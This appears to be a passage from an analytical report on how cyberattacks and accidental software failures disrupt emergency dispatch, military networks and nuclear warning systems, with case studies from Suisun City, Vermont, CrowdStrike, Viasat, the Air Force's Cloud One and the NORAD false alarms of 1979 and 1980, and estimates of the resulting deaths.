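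The city recovered slowly. The council declared a state of emergency on 8 August and was due to meet on 11 August to consider demands from a "person or persons" behind the attack, Local News Matters (2026) reported. The city twice postponed cutting off water to customers with unpaid bills. Every City Hall department was open to the public again by 22 September, more than six weeks after the attack, but dispatchers were still taking calls through the county centre. The mayor expected restoring the full network to take several more months, according to CBS News' *Suisun City fully reopens City Hall weeks after malware incident*.

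The Suisun City attack completed the first two steps of the chain, intrusion and disruption. It did not reach the third because the city's fallback worked for at least six weeks, but that fallback depended on a county centre that the attack had not affected.

### Vermont loses one supplier's software

Three months later, late on Monday 16 November 2026, the software supplier CrossWind Technologies warned Vermont of a possible security threat to Valcour, CrossWind's dispatch and records software. Nearly all of Vermont's police agencies use Valcour, as do many fire and ambulance services, according to DysruptionHub's *Possible cyber incident disrupts CrossWind dispatch system in Vermont* (2026). The state took Valcour offline that night or the next morning (accounts differ) and isolated the systems connected to it.

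Calls to 911 kept arriving because they did not depend on Valcour. Dispatchers in Windham County worked with paper, radio and telephone. Flavin (2026) reported in *Vermont officials take police dispatch and records system offline* that officials had not said whether an intruder had got in, and that the state's chief information officer had seen no evidence of a link to other incidents that week. The outage may turn out to have resulted from a precautionary shutdown rather than an attack.

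Valcour was still down in early December, and the state hoped to have a temporary replacement by the end of the year and to train staff on it in January. One option was to return to the system Valcour had replaced. Brattleboro's police chief, Jeremy Evans, said that the loss "doesn't slow the response time" but leaves officers knowing less about each call (Solsaa, 2026, *Emergency responders turn to pen and paper during cyberthreat-related outage*). An officer might arrive at a house without knowing that a previous visit had ended in violence. This kind of harm is real but hard to count, because nobody can say which encounters would have gone differently.

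Officers could still consult national crime databases, which partly made up for the missing local records. Hackers reportedly entered one of those databases on 19 November, three days after the warning about Valcour. If officers had lost access to the local records and the national databases at the same time, they would have had much less information to work with.

Vermont's outage covered a far larger area than Suisun City's but affected fewer links in the dispatch chain. A whole state can lose the same product when a shared supplier fails, and one town can lose several links at once if they all depend on the city's network. Losing 911 routing is worse for callers than losing dispatch software, because dispatchers can work on paper as long as calls reach them.

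### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The most widespread recent failure of dispatch systems was an accident. CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers, and it withdrew the update 78 minutes later. By then the update had affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The damage was disproportionate because CrowdStrike's customers included airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services.

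CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains how the error got through. The company released new versions of its main program in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. The faulty file belonged to a faster type of update, meant to keep up with new attack methods, that was not released in stages. A bug in the program that checked these files let the faulty one pass. CrowdStrike trusted that check, partly because similar files had worked since March. When computers loaded the file, the software tried to read memory outside the permitted range, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike promised to release such updates in stages too, so that an error would show up on a few machines first.

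The CrowdStrike failure affected emergency centres in different ways. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) describes centres in Phoenix and Portland that could still answer calls but had to record them by hand. In Alaska and in Middletown, Ohio, the failure disrupted 911 calling itself, and officials published alternative numbers. Firefighters in Columbus, Ohio, stopped receiving dispatch information in their vehicles. Landline and mobile networks kept working throughout, so people could still call the alternative numbers.

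| Place | What failed | Fallback | Restored (local time, 19 July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, Colorado | Dispatch software | Manual dispatch | About 2 a.m. |
| Portland, Oregon | Dispatch software | Manual call-taking | By 6 a.m. |
| Phoenix, Arizona | Dispatch software | Paper cards | Shortly before 8 a.m. |
| Alaska | 911 service at many centres | Other phone numbers | 4:30 or 6:45 a.m. (accounts differ) |

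Aurora's software went down at about 10:30 p.m. the night before, Denver7 reported, roughly twenty minutes after the update went out. Its dispatchers then worked by hand for three and a half hours. The City of Portland said its switch to manual call-taking was brief. The update reached Alaska in the early evening, so the trouble there may have lasted eight to ten hours.

Repair took much longer than 78 minutes because withdrawing the file did not remove it from machines that had already received it. Many of those machines crashed on startup before they could download a correction. Technicians had to start each one in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, and some organisations also had to get past disk encryption, as TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reported. Sources disagree about how common manual repair was. The Congressional Research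 Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* found that most customers could reboot and receive the correction automatically.

Several states restored core operations within 24 hours but needed up to a week to repair every machine, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Monitoring and Support During the CrowdStrike Falcon Outage*. Oklahoma had 819 servers and 10,000 other devices to repair. About 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Dispatch centres recovered faster because they needed only a few machines and could repair those first.

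At a later U.S. House hearing, a speaker asked the audience to imagine what a determined state could do if a routine update could cause so much disruption. A hostile update could have been much worse. The accident left data intact, and CrowdStrike was helping with repairs within hours, whereas an attacker could have erased disks and kept CrowdStrike from sending a fix. But dispatchers in Phoenix and Aurora had switched to manual work before anyone repaired their computers, and they could have done the same after an attack.

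### Deaths and delays

The evidence that the CrowdStrike failure disrupted services is much stronger than the evidence that it harmed people. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found that 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34 percent, had service disruptions just after the update, based on outside scans of their internet addresses and data connections. About 58 percent of hospital services recovered within six hours, and about 8 percent took more than 48. The scans can detect that a system stopped responding, but not whether a patient waited longer or died.

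Two accidental failures in national phone systems give better evidence of what happens when emergency calls fail. On 25 June 2023 a fault disrupted the British 999 service for ten and a half hours. BT answers these calls and passes them to the emergency services. Its first attempt to switch to its backup system failed because the instructions were poor and staff did not know the procedure. The regulator, Ofcom, counted nearly 14,000 failed attempts by 12,392 callers but had no confirmed reports of serious harm. In September 2025 a failure at the Australian phone company Optus blocked several hundred emergency calls over about 13 hours. Officials linked three deaths to it, though this does not establish that a prompt answer would have saved those people. The difference in outcomes may be due to chance, or to how many callers got through on a second attempt.

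The effect of delay is easier to study. Anupam Jena and colleagues used marathons as a natural experiment because they close roads without changing who falls ill. In 11 cities between 2002 and 2012, they compared older Americans admitted to hospital for a heart attack or cardiac arrest on marathon days with similar patients admitted on other days. Ambulance journeys took 4.4 minutes longer on marathon mornings, and 28.2 percent of the marathon-day patients died within 30 days, compared with 24.9 percent of the others. Delays of a few minutes can therefore kill. However, road closures also slowed patients who travelled by car, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to slower ambulances.

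Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay estimated that from 2016 to 2021, ransomware attacks on hospitals killed between 42 and 67 patients on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65. They compared Medicare patients in hospitals that were attacked with those in hospitals that were not. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from roughly 3 in 100 to 4 in 100. The true toll was probably higher, because they did not count younger patients or people whose ambulances had to go elsewhere, but even ten times their upper figure would be fewer than 700 deaths in six years.

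### When the neighbours fail too

Patients turned away from one hospital go to another. Christian Dameff and colleagues studied this in San Diego in 2021, when ransomware disrupted a hospital group for about a month. At two nearby emergency departments unaffected by the attack, ambulance arrivals rose by 35 percent and the median wait increased from 21 to 31 minutes. The number of patients who left without seeing a doctor more than doubled. A before-and-after study of one city cannot exclude other causes, but these changes are what one would expect if patients from the attacked hospitals had gone to the nearby ones.

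Dispatch centres face the same problem. Suppose two centres each have ten call-takers, receive 120 calls an hour and spend three minutes on each call. Each centre can handle 200 calls an hour. If one closes and the other takes all its calls, 240 an hour arrive and the queue grows by 40 every hour. If the displaced call-takers move too, as Suisun City's did, the queue disappears, provided there are enough desks and phone lines. A third centre might help, but if the whole region is down, calls have to be rerouted to people who do not know the area and may have no radio contact with its crews.

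In October 2024, a technical fault disrupted 911 in various Connecticut cities for several hours. Officials told people who could not get through to send a text message. Centres soon received a flood of non-emergency calls and texts, and officials had to ask people not to test the service, Vermont Public (2024) reported. Public worry can thus add to the load on dispatch centres when they have the least spare capacity.

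Newer 911 systems link centres over internet-based networks, which makes rerouting calls easier but, as the Congressional Research Service warned, also introduces new vulnerabilities. Foster City, another town in the San Francisco Bay Area, suffered a ransomware attack in March 2026, five months before Suisun City's. An attacker with many AI agents might hit both on the same morning. An attacker could also use artificial voices to report large numbers of invented emergencies. Paper cards would not help with these calls, because dispatchers would still have to decide which callers to believe.

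### How far this could go

Americans make about 240 million 911 calls a year, or roughly 650,000 a day. If every 911 centre in the country stopped working, no fallback helped, and one call in a hundred came from someone who would die without a response, about 6,500 more people would die each day. That figure is almost certainly far too high, since it would nearly double the country's daily deaths. Even at that rate, it would take about five months for the deaths to reach a million. An attack on several countries could kill a million people sooner, but the attacker would have to keep many different systems down, whereas dispatchers in Aurora needed only pens and radios to start work again.

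An attack on dispatch alone therefore looks capable of killing dozens or hundreds of people, perhaps thousands if it were national and long, but not a million. It would do more harm during another disaster, such as an earthquake, a heatwave or a long power cut, when many more lives depend on a quick response and crews are already short. Even then, the disaster itself would probably cause most of the deaths. Losing dispatch would add the deaths of people whom rescuers could otherwise have reached in time, so the total could reach a million only if the other disaster were already close to a catastrophe.

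## Attacks on military networks: Viasat in 2022 and the US Air Force cloud in 2026

Armies train officers to carry on without orders because enemies have long disrupted their communications, cutting telegraph wires in the nineteenth century and jamming radios in the twentieth. But a military outage can do more harm than a civilian one, because an enemy may be waiting to exploit it. Falling back on paper makes a police dispatcher a little slower, but a similar delay could cause an air-defence crew to miss an incoming missile.

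### What commanders need from computers

Computers now help commanders send orders, track friendly units, see what the enemy is doing and keep everyone supplied. Digital maps show friendly vehicles as symbols, data links pass radar tracks from one aircraft to another, and databases show which depots hold the shells a gun battery is running low on.

Orders have the best fallbacks, since an officer can send them by voice radio, telephone or messenger, and can give instructions in advance for what to do if no orders arrive. Staff can mark positions on a paper map, but the map goes out of date as units move, which raises the risk of friendly fire. Supply clerks can also work on paper, with more waste. Sensor data is the hardest to replace, because nobody can read out hundreds of radar tracks over a radio fast enough to be useful.

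The US armed forces keep the administrative networks used for office work separate from their classified networks, with one classified network for secret material and another for top-secret material. Operational networks link units in the field and include radios and data links that may never connect to an office computer. The separation is partly physical and partly achieved through encryption, since classified traffic often crosses the same cables as other traffic.

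The barriers sometimes fail. In 2008, malicious software spread to classified and unclassified US systems after someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop in the Middle East. The Pentagon temporarily banned flash drives, and the clean-up reportedly took about 14 months. No public account describes the infection stopping a military operation.

Classification also reflects how much harm a leak would do, which can differ greatly from how much an army needs the system. Much of the movement of troops and equipment is managed on unclassified networks, and private shipping companies and airlines do some of the work. A US Senate inquiry published in 2014 found that hackers linked to China had broken into contractors for the military's transport command at least 20 times in a year, and that the command had known of only two of those break-ins.

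An armed force can also disrupt its own administrative networks. Cyber Daily quoted a message, shared on social media, in which the US Air Force announced that it would block its file-sharing sites across the service after personal and health data were exposed. The block would have been a serious nuisance for thousands of offices, but it would not have affected pilots' radios.

### The attack on Viasat's modems

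On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers began attacking KA-SAT, a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The network provided broadband to homes and businesses across Europe and to some Ukrainian military and government offices.

Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes two overlapping attacks. Shortly after 5 a.m. Kyiv time, a flood of malicious traffic from modems inside Ukraine made it hard for other modems to stay connected. Starting a little over an hour later, modems across much of Europe dropped off the network over about 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect. The intruders had entered through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network used to manage customers' modems. From there they sent commands to many modems at once, overwriting data the modems needed to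 get online.

CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)* reports that the security firm SentinelOne soon identified malicious software that it believed had wiped the modems, and that Viasat agreed this was consistent with its own account. The attack did not damage the satellite or the modems' hardware. A factory reset could restore the modems, but they could not download a repair because they could not connect. The CrowdStrike failure two years later left many computers unable to download a repair for the same reason.

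Viasat's engineers worked out within 36 hours that the memory had been overwritten, according to the summary of the company's DEF CON talk, *Defending KA-SAT*. Replacing the equipment took far longer: Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 modems to distributors by 30 March, but thousands of customers were still offline in May. For many weeks after the first morning, the attackers kept trying to push users off the network while the engineers worked to restore service.

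The European Union's cybersecurity agency counted at least 27,000 affected devices. By Viasat's figures, several thousand of the affected customers were in Ukraine and tens of thousands were in countries that were not at war. Those countries included Poland, Germany, France, the Czech Republic and Britain. The German manufacturer Enercon lost the ability to monitor, control and reset 5,800 wind turbines remotely, in some cases for weeks, but the turbines went on generating electricity under automatic control.

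Britain, the United States and the European Union blamed Russia on 10 May 2022. Russia denies carrying out such attacks.

### How much did Ukraine's army lose?

In September 2022 Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, told the journalist Kim Zetter that the Ukrainian army relied mainly on landlines, with satellite links as a backup, and that the loss of communications from the Viasat attack would have been huge only if the landlines had failed too. He said people had misunderstood his remark, made three weeks into the war, about a "huge loss in communications" at its outset. Many later accounts treat that remark as proof that the attack crippled Ukrainian command.

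Zhora had reasons to play down the damage while the war continued, and neither statement included figures. The later statement fits better with the course of the fighting, since Ukrainian forces resisted from the first morning and had driven the Russians back from Kyiv by early April. Some units may still have lost contact at a bad moment, and soldiers may have died as a result.

Viasat said the attack spared its government users, while CCDCOE lists military and government modems among those disabled. These statements could both be true, because Viasat was referring to government customers it managed directly. A Ukrainian agency that had bought an ordinary subscription through a distributor would have been on the consumer part of the network, which the attackers hit.

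Ukraine quickly found a substitute. On 26 February its digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and the first terminals arrived two days later. Ukraine had not planned on this fallback, which was unusual because it depended on a private company that already had thousands of satellites in orbit and spare terminals to send. Starlink then became so useful to the army that it was a new point of failure. On 24 July 2025 a software fault at SpaceX took the service down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and Ukraine's drone commander, Robert Brovdi, said it had failed along the entire front.

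The Viasat attack reached the disruption stage of the chain from intrusion to mass harm. It might have gone further if the attackers had also disabled Ukraine's landlines that morning. Preparing both attacks would have meant learning a second, very different network in advance, and AI agents could reduce the skilled work this takes.

### Cloud One and its control plane

Cloud One is a shared computing platform where the US Air Force runs applications that would otherwise need their own servers. The Air Force started it in 2017, using capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and celebrated its 150th application in 2024, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Cloud One expands in midst of Great Power Competition*. On 27 November 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had broken into it. The Reuters story, published in The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One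 computing platform* (2026), named some of the applications on the platform.

| Application | What it does | What an enemy could want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-Based Command and Control | Combines air-defence radar and other data from across North America | To learn where coverage is weak, or to falsify the picture |
| Theater Integrated Combat Munitions System | Tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations | To learn how long stocks would last, or to misdirect deliveries |
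| Logistics and maintenance | Follows spare parts and repairs | To learn which aircraft can fly |
| Personnel and pay | Keeps staff records and pays wages | To find people to blackmail or recruit |

The last column is inference. Nobody has reported that the intruders opened any of these applications.

The report was alarming because one source claimed that the intruders had used a software vulnerability to reach the platform's control plane. Rees (2026), in *Air Force Cloud One Breach*, distinguishes the control plane from the data plane, which holds applications and their data. Administrators run the platform from the control plane, which typically controls who may log in, which machines can talk to one another, which updates get installed and what the system records about its users.

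Whoever controls the control plane can potentially get into many applications. The Reuters source compared it to a universal remote that intruders could in theory use to check the status of military aircraft or follow the movement of spare parts. Some applications may still be protected, for example if they encrypt their data with keys held elsewhere. But the more applications share a control plane, the more of them a single vulnerability can expose, which is how a common-cause failure starts.

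### What Reuters and the Associated Press reported

Reuters drew on five anonymous sources, three of whom confirmed the breach. Two of the three said that the Air Force had discovered it during an upgrade in the month or so before the report, and that the discovery had caused disruption across the platform. The Air Force stopped moving back-office applications onto Cloud One, and some users lost their administrator rights. Updates to applications already on the platform were blocked just as the technology industry was disclosing a new batch of serious vulnerabilities. Blocking updates keeps an intruder from using the update process, but it also leaves known flaws open, which becomes more dangerous as AI tools find flaws faster.

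A day later, the Associated Press' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026) gave a much calmer account. It called the breach a minor nuisance that had not affected any mission-critical or classified system, and said that the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had dealt with the threat. This account came from one anonymous person familiar with the incident, though people have repeated it as an official finding. On the record, the Pentagon had given a general assurance that its mission-critical operations and applications were safe, and the Air Force declined to discuss specific systems.

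Reuters could be right about the access and the Associated Press about the effect if the intruders reached a layer from which they could have entered the air-defence application but did not enter it. Alternatively, investigators may simply have found no trace of further intrusion. That would be less reassuring, because the control plane usually governs the logs in which such traces would appear.

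The Associated Press dated the intrusion to early 2026, and it was apparently discovered in October or November, so the hackers may have had access for more than half a year. In 2023 the platform's managers had claimed a "100% success rate" against attempted intrusions, but such a figure can include only the attempts that defenders notice.

Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force, argued in DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) that the service should detect such intrusions within minutes. Chaillan has long criticised the Air Force for neglecting the defences he asked for, so he is not a neutral witness, but half a year is a long time to detect an intrusion by any standard. The platform may also have changed contractors during that time. DefenseScoop reported that Leidos took over in May, whereas Reuters dated the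 change to 2025.

Nobody has publicly identified the hackers, the vulnerability they used, the applications they opened or any data they took. Their purpose is also unknown, since a long, undetected stay would suit both spying and preparing to cause damage in a later war. Chaillan and Taylar Rajic, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, both thought the hackers probably had not needed AI, though the hackers may have used it anyway.

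Even stolen pay and supply records would help an enemy. Rajic doubted that the loss of "non-essential" data was harmless, and asked how well the Air Force protects its classified systems if intruders can reach the others so easily. That is a fair question, but the classified systems may be much better protected, since militaries separate networks so they can spend more on guarding some than others.

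Ma reports that in October 2026 hackers raised the temperature of freezers across Europe and at US military bases enough to spoil the food. In peacetime, a base can buy more food. The same attack on refrigerated blood or vaccines in a war zone would be more serious, though its effects would still be local.

### Can intruders reach the weapons?

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published its first study of this question, *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, in October 2018. It reviewed security tests the Pentagon ran between 2012 and 2017 on weapons under development. Testers routinely found vulnerabilities that could have stopped a weapon from doing its job. They took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of weak passwords and unencrypted communications. In one test, two people took an hour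 to get into a system and a day to gain full control of it. Program officials told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and dismissed some of the test results as unrealistic.

Software in such weapons can aim a missile, fly an aircraft or maintain a pilot's oxygen supply, so a successful attack could kill people directly. GAO also thought the known flaws were only a fraction of the total, because the Pentagon had not tested every program and the tests did not imitate the most capable attackers. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) reported GAO's conclusion that the Pentagon probably had a generation of weapons designed without enough thought for cybersecurity.

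These findings are now old, and people often overstate them. The weapons were unfinished, and GAO warned that a flaw found in development may be gone by the time troops receive the system. Testers also often start with access that a foreign enemy would first have to gain. In one test that the journalist Lygaas highlighted, the weapon kept remote attackers out and failed only against insiders. Most importantly, the testers attacked one weapon at a time, and an army that lost control of one type of missile launcher would still have all its other weapons.

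When GAO looked again in March 2021, the Pentagon had improved its testing and given programs better access to experts, but it was poor at putting security into contracts. Three of the five programs GAO examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements, and manufacturers have little reason to build in protection that the buyer has not asked for.

Public evidence since then is thin. The Pentagon's testing office began keeping some of its findings in a restricted edition of its annual report, because a list of flaws helps enemies. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office from 94 staff to 46. Both changes make it harder for outsiders to tell whether weapons have become less secure, but neither is evidence that they have. AI could make weapons more or less secure, depending on whether testers or enemies first use it to search the older software for flaws.

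### Has an outage ever stopped an army?

Malicious software has kept military aircraft on the ground. In January 2009 a worm called Conficker infected the French navy's internal network, and French press reports said some fighters could not fly for about two days because their crews could not download flight plans. The navy went back to using telephone, fax and post. France was not fighting at sea at the time, so the disruption did little harm.

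Russia made a much larger attempt in December 2023, when hackers wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's biggest mobile phone company, and cut off about 24 million subscribers. Restoring full service took more than a week. Some air-raid sirens failed, putting civilians at risk. Illia Vitiuk, then head of cybersecurity at Ukraine's security service, said the attack had little effect on the army because the army did not depend on commercial phone networks. Vitiuk, like Zhora, was speaking for a country at war, but Russia made no visible advance afterward that would contradict him.

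Cutting an army off from its leaders is difficult even with bombs. In the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft spent about six weeks attacking Iraq's telephone exchanges, command posts, and bridges that carried cables. The official American study of the air campaign concluded that the attacks never completely cut Baghdad's communications with its forces. Iraq had spare communication routes and could send messengers, neither of which a cyberattack would have affected.

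The clearest evidence that losing a network can change a battle comes from February 2026, when SpaceX, the supplier of Starlink, and the Ukrainian government blocked terminals that were not on an approved list. These included smuggled terminals that Russian units in Ukraine had been using. Russian military bloggers complained of confusion at the front. Within days Ukrainian troops retook about 200 square kilometres, their fastest advance since 2023, and the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, judged that they were probably taking advantage of the cut-off. Other factors may have contributed, and Russia's army kept fighting and looked for replacements. Still, an attacker who could cut off an enemy's network in the same way would have an effective weapon, at least for a few days.

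Timing accounts for much of the difference between these cases. The Russian units had come to depend on Starlink, and they lost it when Ukrainian troops were close enough to attack. Ukraine's army still had working landlines when it lost Viasat. States therefore have good reason to save such attacks until their own forces are ready to move. When American troops seized Venezuela's president in January 2026, General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said Cyber Command was among the organisations that had helped open a path for their aircraft. American forces also bombed targets during the raid, so it is very hard for outsiders to tell how much the hacking contributed.

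### Losing communications and supplies together

No public case shows an army losing its communications and its supply systems to cyberattack at the same time, so any estimate of the effect has to rest on reasoning. Each system is part of the backup for the other. Units can radio in what they need if the supply database fails, and clerks can use the database to send each unit its usual load if the radios fail. If both fail, the clerks don't know what the units need and can't tell them what is coming.

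Suppose a brigade has enough ammunition for three days of fighting, and a convoy from the depot takes one day to arrive. With working radios, the brigade can wait until the end of the second day to request more. Without them, it must send a messenger, who also takes a day and so has to leave by the end of the first day, before anyone knows how fierce the fighting will be. If the depot has also lost its records and clerks need a day to count the stock, the messenger has to leave as the fighting begins. The numbers are invented, but they show how delays that are each manageable can together leave a brigade without ammunition.

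An army can protect itself with larger stocks and simpler procedures, but these cost money and look wasteful in peacetime. Cloud One was instead meant to save effort by bringing command, supply and personnel applications onto one platform. A failure there could cut off information about radar tracks and missile stocks at the same time, although radios and paper inventories at each base would survive.

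A joint failure like this would matter most to a force that has to cross an ocean. American officials have said since 2024 that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, has hidden in the networks of US power, water, transport and communications companies, including on the Pacific island of Guam, so that it can disrupt them in a crisis. If an attack on these networks delayed American reinforcements by two weeks in a war over Taiwan, it might affect who won, even if the attackers never broke into a classified system.

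A cyberattack could decide a war without causing a million deaths, though. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in January 2026 that almost four years of fighting in Ukraine had killed up to 325,000 Russian and 140,000 Ukrainian soldiers. That is up to 465,000 military deaths in Europe's largest war since 1945, in which both armies' communications were damaged many times. To reach the threshold of a million deaths, a cyberattack on conventional forces would probably have to start or greatly widen a war at least that large, and most of the deaths would then come from ordinary weapons. A cyberattack could also shorten a war by making one side's position hopeless.

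The danger is much greater if one of the countries has nuclear weapons and its leaders cannot tell what the attacker intends. Air-defence radars that track bombers and cruise missiles are used for both conventional and nuclear defence, so a general who loses radar data for an hour may have to decide whether the cause is a faulty software update, spying or the start of an attack.

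## Nuclear warning and command: the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 and the lost contact of 2010

A missile fired from Russia would reach the United States in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the American coast might take only half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. To fire back before the missile landed, leaders would have to detect the attack, judge whether it was real, choose a response and get the order out. Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures through which a state decides whether to use nuclear weapons and carries out that decision. A cyberattack on it could be dangerous even if it couldn't launch a weapon, because a convincing false warning might lead a president to launch.

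### From a launch to an order

The American system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that it has about 250 separate parts on the ground, in the air and in space.

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's rocket motors shortly after launch, and radars on the ground detect the missile itself some minutes later. The two methods rely on different physics, so they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Something in the atmosphere or on the ground can produce an infrared signal like that of a rocket motor, but it will not also produce the radar track of an incoming missile.

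Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command, then assess the data. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes the three levels of conference call they used in 1980 to share it with three other command posts. Duty officers held a "missile display conference" when a sensor picked up something that needed explaining. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A "missile attack conference" would have brought in the president, but nobody had ever called one. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 about possible threats to North America. Only four alarms led to a threat assessment conference between the start of 1979 and the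 senators' report in October 1980.

The president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Military leaders advise the president over a secure conference call, and an aide carries a satchel with prepared war plans, but neither the generals nor Congress can overrule the order. The president then reads a personal code from a card to prove to officers at the Pentagon that the order is genuine, and Strategic Command passes the order to bombers, submarines and missile silos.

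| Stage | Time | Failure that can start here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites shortly after launch, radars several minutes later | False warning, or a missed attack |
| Assessment | Six to eight minutes in the false alarm of November 1979 | False warning |
| Decision | Under 10 minutes, by some analysts' estimate | Hasty response to a false warning |
| Authentication and transmission | Whatever remains of the 30 minutes | Blocked order, or an unauthorised one |

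With a missile from a nearby submarine, an assessment as slow as the one in 1979 would leave about seven minutes for everything else.

The president does not have to launch within those minutes. Missile submarines at sea would probably survive a first strike, so a president can wait to see whether warheads land. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on "launch under attack", which means firing before the enemy's missiles arrive. But the option still exists. Its defenders say that it strengthens deterrence and that no president would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. Critics reply that a false alarm cannot start a war if the president is unable to launch until the facts are clear. The two sides mostly disagree about how a frightened person would behave with seven minutes left, which no evidence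 settles.

### Three ways the system can fail

A false warning could lead a state to fire at an enemy that has not attacked. A blocked order would stop a state from firing after its leader had decided to. In an unauthorised launch, someone fires without the authority to do so.

Protecting against one of these failures can make another more likely. Adding channels and giving more officers the codes helps an order get through, but it also creates more ways to misuse a weapon. Since the 1960s the United States has fitted weapons with electronic locks called permissive action links, which reduce unauthorised use but add another step that has to work. In the 1980s the Soviet Union put much more emphasis on ensuring that it could retaliate, with a semi-automatic system called Perimeter for use if an attack killed the leadership. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact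 with the leaders, a few officers in a bunker could have sent launch orders to the whole missile force.

In *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), Andrew Futter, a British scholar of nuclear weapons, similarly divides cyberattacks on nuclear forces into those meant to cause a launch or explosion and those meant to prevent one. A state at war has an obvious motive to prevent its enemy's launch. It is much harder to imagine why anyone would want to cause one, except perhaps terrorists or a third country that wants two rivals to destroy each other. An attacker could still set off a false alarm while trying to do something else.

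### November 1979: a test on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a huge Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bombers and land-based missiles. According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

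NORAD had been testing software on its operational computers, and data simulating an attack had reached the live warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, and many people still repeat that account. The archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion.

Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would run a nuclear war, although the president was not on board. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces were put on alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, writes that bombers and missiles went on full alert. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Jimmy Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that no nuclear forces had raised their readiness. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Brown's account within two weeks of the incident. Brown had reason to play down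 the incident, but he also had the records. Later writers may have confused it with the alarms of June 1980, when bomber crews did start their engines.

The other command posts received some data straight from the sensors, and within 60 seconds officers there had noticed that it did not match the display. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the satellites, which were working normally, had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles. Brown wrote that officers had ruled the attack false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident.

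Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials sent a reply so curt that one State Department adviser thought it insulting. Brezhnev's concern was reasonable, because Soviet officers might have detected the American aircraft taking off and wondered why. When reporters asked the following year whether an alert on one side could trigger an alert on the other, an American official could only express hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

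NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before the alarm but had not received the money. Afterwards it got a separate test centre, which cost 16 million dollars, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Before the centre opened, test data entered the system as real twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. In the first case, a radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. In the second, an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Memos in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) show that staff caught both errors immediately because generals were monitoring the tests, and that no forces reacted.

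Nobody found out exactly how the November data got through. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person or a computer had caused it. Moving the tests elsewhere was a sound way to avoid the fault, but it did not explain what had caused it.

### June 1980: twos instead of zeros

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more missiles. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. Officers at NORAD said by phone that they had no sign of any missiles. The Strategic Air Command display cleared, then showed land-based missiles. Later, the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched ones.

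The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. A conference at that level also triggered routine precautions, so a command aircraft in the Pacific took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed there was no threat.

NORAD constantly sent a message to the other command posts to check its lines to them. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm by randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. When NORAD ran the equipment in the same way on 6 June to find the fault, the error recurred and the bomber crews started their engines again. Brown later told Carter that the chip had not failed again in tests.

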